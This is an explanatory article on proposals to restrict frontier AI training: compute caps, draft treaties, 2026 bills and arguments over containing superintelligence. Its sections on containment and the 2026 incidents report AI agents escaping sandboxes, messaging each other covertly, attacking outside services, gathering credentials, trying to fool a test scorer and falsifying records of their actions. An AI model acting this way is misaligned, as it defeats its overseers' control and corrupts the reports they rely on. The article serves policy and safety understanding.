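# Restricting Frontier AI Training to Prevent Superintelligence

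## What restricting AI training means

Restricting AI training means limiting, by law or agreement, the computation that developers use to create more capable AI models. Most people who propose it want to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that no one could control such a system. Their proposals range from mandatory reporting of large training runs to an international treaty against building superintelligence. No government has enacted a ban, but legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States introduced bills for one in September 2026.

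### Two senses of containment

Writers on AI safety use "containment" to mean either confining an existing system or preventing a system from being made. To confine a system, a developer runs it in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from outside networks), limits the tools it can use and monitors what it does. Limits on training are containment in the preventive sense.

Confining an AI system protects people only as long as it cannot get out. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of an internal sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Preventing a system from being trained does not depend on confinement, but it is harder because it has to cover everyone able to train the system, while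 a developer can build a sandbox alone. Prevention also means losing any good the system might have done.

Prevention in this sense need not be permanent. The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They propose postponing superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

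### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Most frontier models are large language models, which are neural networks with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Engineers write a training procedure that sets these parameters, rather than programming the model's behaviour line by line.

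Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes this loss as measuring how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

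The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. The pretraining loss does not measure these gains. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore let a developer keep improving a model through reinforcement learning.

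Using a trained model is called inference. During inference, the model answers questions or works as an agent while its parameters stay fixed. Most proposals for restricting training would let inference on existing models continue, which creates a practical difficulty because the same chips can do both. Scher and colleagues therefore begin their chip-monitoring scheme by determining whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, since much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts.

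The three inputs to AI training are compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the arithmetic the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Algorithms are the training methods, including the design of the network. Data is the text used for pretraining and the tasks used for reinforcement learning.

Of the three, compute is the easiest to put a number on. A standard estimate for pretraining is

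C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To work out how each parameter should change, they perform about four more. (In models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, N counts only the ones in use.)

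For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the estimate gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues list similar figures for two well-known open models of 2025, about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak and might sustain 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about 17 days, while 16 would take about 30 years.

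The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs, and the small experiments that come before a big run, so a regulator who relied on it alone would undercount the compute used.

### Why most proposals start with chips

That gap between 17 days and 30 years is a large part of the case for controlling compute. Training a frontier model quickly requires thousands of specialised chips in one place or in close communication, which are hard to hide and expensive to buy. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, 16 H100s cost on the order of $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size. At the same price per chip, the ten thousand in the example would cost about $300 million.

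The supply of AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines for making them come only from the Dutch firm ASML. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need is another bottleneck. Inspectors at a handful of factories could in principle count new chips as they leave. There is no comparable way to track the other two inputs, data and algorithms, because a dataset can be copied onto a disk in hours and an algorithm may be an idea that a researcher takes to a new employer.

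Chip controls have weaknesses that their advocates admit. Governments would first have to find the very large number of chips already sold. Better algorithms and data also let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so governments would have to lower a FLOP limit every year to keep it equally strict. A finished model is a file that thieves could copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Scher and colleagues respond to algorithmic progress by adding restrictions on research to their limits on chips. They also warn that delay makes the job harder, because chips may spread and supply-chain bottlenecks may ease.

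### From reporting to prohibition

The mildest proposals are reporting duties, which require developers to disclose certain facts but don't limit what they train. IFP recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automating AI research and to report incidents, and that it protect whistleblowers. Some disclosure already happens without a law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well staff oversee its AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Reporting matters for restriction because a regulator could hardly write or enforce a stricter rule without such facts.

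Licensing goes further by requiring a developer to get permission before a large training run or a release, which the regulator can refuse. Scher and colleagues reject this as a defence against superintelligence. They argue that nobody, including the regulators who would judge the applications, knows how to give advanced AI the values its makers intend. This objection is serious when the licence is for superintelligence itself, but weaker for a system whose dangers examiners can test. Regulators who don't know how to judge applications could also refuse to license anything above a certain size, though the licence would then be a cap.

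Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches given levels of capability, without necessarily stopping. IFP calls the term vague and tries to define it more precisely. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push its chips and staff towards serving existing models to more users, developing applications, or research on safety and on society's defences. Progress under this scheme could still be much faster than it is today. Kaplan recounts a stricter idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would commit to stay below a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. People who favour pacing may therefore disagree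 about whether a developer should ever have to stop and wait.

A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP. The run in the worked example, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed that limit, but a run one-tenth the size would be legal. A cap is clearer than pacing, but it restricts only compute. Researchers could keep improving algorithms, so models trained under the cap would keep getting better.

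A halt stops all training and research that would make frontier models more capable. MIRI's draft proposes a halt that would combine a cap on training with limits on research, while letting people keep using current AI.

Prohibition is a ban on developing superintelligence itself. It is the most severe proposal because no licence or safety measure would make that development lawful while the ban lasted. But it is looser than a halt in one respect, since a company could legally keep improving its models up to the forbidden level. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so a ban that names only the outcome gives inspectors nothing to check until it may be too late. This is presumably why the treaty drafts include more than a ban. Miotti's draft bans human-level AI and superintelligence in one paragraph and sets a compute threshold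 in another, and the MIRI draft follows its opening ban with limits on training.

Two national bills introduced in September 2026, one American and one British, would ban superintelligent AI. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes them as a response to fears of AI systems escaping human control. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, carries prison terms of up to 20 years, according to *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (TechSpot, 2026). Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced the British bill. More than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

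### Letters and drafts, 2023 to 2026

The public campaign began in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought the letter too weak and wanted an indefinite pause.

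Later that year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted the idea as a treaty. It would cap training at 10^24 FLOP and require developers who exceeded 10^21 FLOP to show that they were following safety rules. States would meet at least once a year to review the cap as algorithms improved. An international agency could lift the cap if there was compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

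In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is much shorter and demands more. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. The text sets no test for either condition and names no one to judge whether they are met. Scher and colleagues note that tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025. The campaign group Ekō ran the same petition and collected 5,000 of the signatures. The institute lists an unusually mixed group of supporters, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

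MIRI published its draft agreement the following month. It has fifteen articles, caps training at the same 10^24 FLOP as Miotti's treaty, and puts the United States and China at the head of the coalition.

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier AI companies wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political means needed for a deliberate slowdown across all companies. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has since argued at length for pacing, as well as Pachocki, Kaplan and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early version had 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

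Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a tally of the letter's signatories from the day of publication: 546 at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, together about 4% of the staff those companies had on LinkedIn. But senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

Mowshowitz stresses that the employees who signed want mechanisms ready for a future slowdown and are not asking for one now. This let people sign even if they disagreed about whether it is already time to slow down. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought the wording too soft for the danger. He objected in particular to the opening reference to AI's potential, because he thinks that potential includes wiping out humanity. The supporters of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 campaign led by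 popular online video creators, go further than the employees and call for a global slowdown through international agreements.

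## Why act before training instead of containing a finished system

Instead of holding back from training, a developer could build a superintelligence, confine it in a secure facility and study it there. Advocates of restriction think this would be too late. Their argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence whose goals conflicted with human interests could do harm that nobody could undo.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe.
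3. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce dangerous capability.
4. People may be unable to confine a finished system, or to recall it after someone has copied its weights.

Proponents of training restrictions conclude that the safe point to act is before training. Their argument assumes that superintelligence is close enough that waiting is risky, which many sceptics deny.

### Irreversible harm

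Scher and colleagues separate AI takeover from most other dangers of AI. They think humanity could probably survive economic collapse, AI-assisted cyberattacks or new biological weapons. But a system that permanently disempowered humanity would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. It might kill people to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that didn't include human survival.

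An AI can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because money, computers and freedom from interruption help with almost any task. This is the usual answer to sceptics who doubt that a very capable AI would seek power at all, since animals evolved to compete for food and status, whereas developers train language models to predict text and complete tasks. In a small example from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some OpenAI agents that were taking a test stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might help the group, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody had asked them to do this. Models trained on tasks can therefore gather power as a means to an end, though the episode doesn't show whether a more capable system would hold on to that power against people who tried to take it back.

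Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents had to assume that someone had developed AI able to outperform humans at every task, so their answers don't reflect any doubt about whether that will happen. Their expertise was in building AI, which doesn't make them good forecasters of its effects.

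Individual estimates are also hard to compare. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% probability of AI turning out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Scher and colleagues, who collected these figures, argue that even 10% is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Their argument holds even if the estimates are quite inaccurate, but not for someone who believes the true figure is close to zero.

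### Making a superintelligence safe

Developers train a model's behaviour instead of programming it, so they can't directly set its goals. Scher and colleagues point to problems that developers have failed to fix in existing models. Users can still get answers that the developer tried to block by wording their requests a certain way, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in how a task is scored. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers can't solve these problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder ones before superintelligence arrives.

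OpenAI's investigation of the July incident supports the case for acting before training. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, its agents tried more and more often to cheat by probing the computer systems around them. Training then reinforced the habit. Staff measured the trend only afterwards, using monitoring tools they had improved with hindsight.

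The best reply accepts that the premise is true now but disputes how long it will stay true. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says current models provide rich evidence about how to build AI well. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Others hope that AI systems will do much of this work themselves. Scher and colleagues expect that alignment could take decades, and if they are right, a short slowdown would help little.

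### Predicting dangerous capability

Developers choose the size of a training run, but they learn what a model can do by testing it, and testing is becoming less informative. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what the tests could measure. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

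If capability grows smoothly, a developer might not need to predict much, because it could train in stages, test after each one and stop at the first warning sign, but a smooth average doesn't show when a particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks, will become dangerous. There is some evidence of smooth growth. The length of task that Anthropic's models could complete in half of attempts rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

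Harm can also begin before a training stage ends. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message for one another on May 12, during a training run. An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. Containment that began only after training would have missed this, because the model was already acting on the systems around it.

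### Confinement and recall

Recalling a model is simple only while its developer holds every copy of the weights. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model in the July incident, but no company could do this after publishing the weights for download or after a thief had copied them.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviews earlier work on confining AI systems, also called "boxing", and judges it unlikely to hold a powerful one. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks a truly leakproof box is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system whose output nobody ever saw would be useless, and any output that people read could influence them. Developers could limit a system to answering yes-or-no questions, for example, which would lower the risk but also remove much of the reason for building it.

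### The computability argument

The best-known attempt to prove that confinement must fail is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021). Its argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide this correctly for every program and input.

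Containment, as they define it, requires a procedure that stops a program whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The procedure therefore needs a test, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and always determines correctly whether program R with input D will harm people. They prove that no such test exists:

1. Suppose that Harm(R, D) exists.
2. Take any program T with any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful.
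3. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step only if T stops. Applied to HaltHarm, the test therefore gives the answer "harmful" exactly when T stops on I.
4. Anyone with the test could use it to solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So the test cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program a general-purpose computer can run, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

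The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out any single test that works for all possible programs. People may still be able to show that a particular program is harmless, as they easily can for one that prints a greeting and stops. Yampolskiy also notes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Nor does the proof depend on intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, within the limits of its memory, and its owner can still keep it off the internet.

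The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires. A guard who blocked every program he could not confirm was harmless would protect people, but he would fail the definition because he would also block harmless programs. A wall or a missing network cable prevents some kinds of harm without anyone having to predict them.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as intended, works for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. They argue that a system that could help with epidemics or climate change could not operate under such restrictions. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon prove a superintelligence safe, but it is a judgement about engineering, to which the halting problem adds little.

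Rice's theorem extends Turing's result on the halting problem to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. No procedure can decide for all programs whether they are superintelligent, so people might not know when superintelligence had arrived. The same limit would apply to a regulator who tried to judge in advance which programs would become superintelligent. A compute cap avoids this limit because a regulator can count operations without judging a program's behaviour.

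### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with each other and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the attack. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. In less than a week the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

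The agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to cheat, but they mistakenly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

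In the incident, models well short of superintelligence defeated a leading company's isolation measures by cooperating in a way nobody had planned. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, nine days after they first broke into Hugging Face's systems. But the test was a poor example of strict confinement. OpenAI says it had applied weaker safeguards than it uses for public products, and the sandboxes shared an internal service that could reach the internet. A facility with no outside connection would have been harder to escape. METR did not assess the safeguards, so the public account of them comes from OpenAI.

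Amodei writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR also documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. However, a count of incidents doesn't show how strictly the agents were confined in each case.

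METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. His forecast assumes that capability will grow faster than developers' ability to correct such behaviour.

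### AI systems doing AI research

The main reason to expect superintelligence soon is that AI systems may start to design and build their own, more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable, but that AI is already speeding up the company's research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

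Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. One standard exercise involves speeding up the code that trains a small model. Claude achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, rated the best model's proposed next step as better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. The first result therefore doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

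OpenAI's results are uneven as well. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to the company's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

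METR tried to measure the overall effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

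Later in November, METR published results on harder, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly where a computer could check the answer, but remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This matters for self-improvement because choosing a research direction is hard to score automatically, and so hard to teach through reinforcement learning.

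Work that AI can't speed up limits the pace of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the total speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI did 90% of the work instantly while people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic already faces a mild form of this limit because its staff struggle to review the code that Claude writes. But a tenfold speedup would still be enormous, so this limit would do little to help anyone who needs time to prepare.

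Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee rapid progress to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI must supply more research labour, that labour must increase total research effort even if compute stays fixed, and the added effort must produce still more capable AI. He finds strong new evidence for the first step but only a little for the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later. He is now much more confident that automation is near, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

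Technology writer Ramez Naam doubts even the shorter forecast. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's tests with data on real work inside AI companies. The forecasts put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. This seriously weakens benchmark-based predictions of when superintelligence will arrive. But OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, so AI is also improving quickly at real work. The evidence makes a large further acceleration plausible within a few years but does not establish that it will end in superintelligence.

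### Where the last safe stopping point lies

A person could accept all four premises and still not want to stop training today, because researchers learn about dangerous behaviour from models capable of it. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason, and compares studying the weaker models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now wants slower progress, with time to study and safeguard each model before building a better one.

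Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because they fear that progress from there to superintelligence might take only months or a few years. Both positions depend on recognising the last safe stopping point before passing it, which nobody can do reliably if the third premise is true. Stopping too early would delay useful AI and deprive safety researchers of better models to study, but the harm from stopping too late might be permanent. The case for an early limit therefore rests more on this difference in consequences than on any proof that confinement is impossible.

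## Caps on training compute

A compute cap is the simplest limit that applies before training, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed version.

### How the cap works

The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Anyone may do smaller runs without telling the authorities.

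Training compute is usually estimated as roughly six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a developer reaches the upper limit of 10^24 operations by training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens, and the lower limit of 10^22 by training one with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

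Before a training run between the two limits, the developer's government must give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. It can also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

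A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which covers reinforcement learning and any other training after pretraining. The draft also counts all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could try to stop anyone from greatly improving these published models, even though they could not stop people from using them.

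A cap also needs a rule for what counts as one operation, because chips can work with numbers of different precision. Scher and colleagues would count the operations as performed, convert them to their 16-bit equivalent, and use the higher of the two totals, so a developer couldn't lower the count by switching to 8-bit numbers. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting the others, so the 10^24 limit in that earlier treaty is not necessarily the same as Scher and colleagues' limit.

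### Why the limit is below existing models

DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its predecessor DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3 × 10^24, would both have been illegal under this cap. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit slightly below such models because it is uncertain what scale of training is dangerous, and they would rather set the limit too low than too high. They expected models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be safe, given the algorithms of mid-2025.

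They also wanted a margin for algorithmic progress, because developers would have better methods and data by the time a treaty took effect. They assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a 10^24 run would take about 15 months to match what a run of DeepSeek-R1's size could achieve in August 2025, so the margin had run out by the end of 2026. This doesn't make a 10^24 run dangerous, since DeepSeek-R1 was not, but the same cap would now allow more capable models than it would have when they proposed it.

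Arms control offers precedents for a limit below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

### How algorithmic progress erodes the cap

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r every year. After t years, a run of C FLOP will produce as capable a model as a run of C × r^t FLOP would today. An unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP will therefore match today's 10^24 run when r^t = 100, which gives

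t = ln 100 / ln r

This takes about 4.2 years if r is 3 and about 2.6 years if r is 6. The table adds a slower and a faster rate, and shows how large a run would have to be today to match a 10^24 run done five years from now.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10^22 run matches today's 10^24 run | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 run in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
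| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 9-fold | 2.1 | 6 × 10^28 FLOP |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the threefold rate in 2024 from past progress in language models. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. These estimates describe past progress and may not hold now, because they predate the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores on its combined index of benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and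 reinforcement learning. Some of that acceleration may come from extra compute, so it doesn't show that algorithmic progress also doubled.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

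Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

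The result is very sensitive to k. The three families gave central estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Across that range, a 10^22 run might match today's 10^24 run in 14 months or never. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their central estimate rose to ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods at each date rather than the most capable models.

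The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the run. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain could be only 20-fold for small models trained with 10^16 FLOP. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports pretraining experiments at up to 10^19 FLOP that combined training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

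These results give some hope that a cap would slow the progress that weakens it, because some improvements may have their full effect only in runs larger than the cap allows. But even 10^19 FLOP is a thousandth of the unmonitored limit, so the experiments can't show how fast the cap would weaken. Patel and Han's result suggests that much of this weakening would continue under a ban on new algorithms if people could still improve the data.

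Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the average rate. Another such advance could weaken a cap by as much before governments could respond.

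A fixed cap on training compute would slow AI down even if better algorithms and data weakened its effect over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms and data also improve threefold a year, the combined effect is like a fifteenfold yearly increase in compute. A fixed cap would reduce this to threefold. That would be a large slowdown, but not enough to postpone superintelligence for decades, so Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research.

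### What Anthropic's disclosure means for a cap

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, backslashN quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and says that the totals include post-training. In a reply, Vladimir_Nesov stresses that the statement covers only most of the models. Anthropic's largest may therefore have used more.

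A cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the year's Claude models, including some that pushed the frontier forward. It might have blocked the largest runs, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from improving its models. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be far stricter, but if research continued and the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, a legal run would match one of today's 10^26 runs in 4.2 years, and would match today's smaller runs sooner.

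The disclosure also shows how little outsiders know about the training runs a cap would regulate. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had said leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That may be right for some companies' largest models, but it is more than ten times too high for most of Anthropic's. A regulator who based a limit on public estimates could easily set it so high that hardly any developer would reach it.

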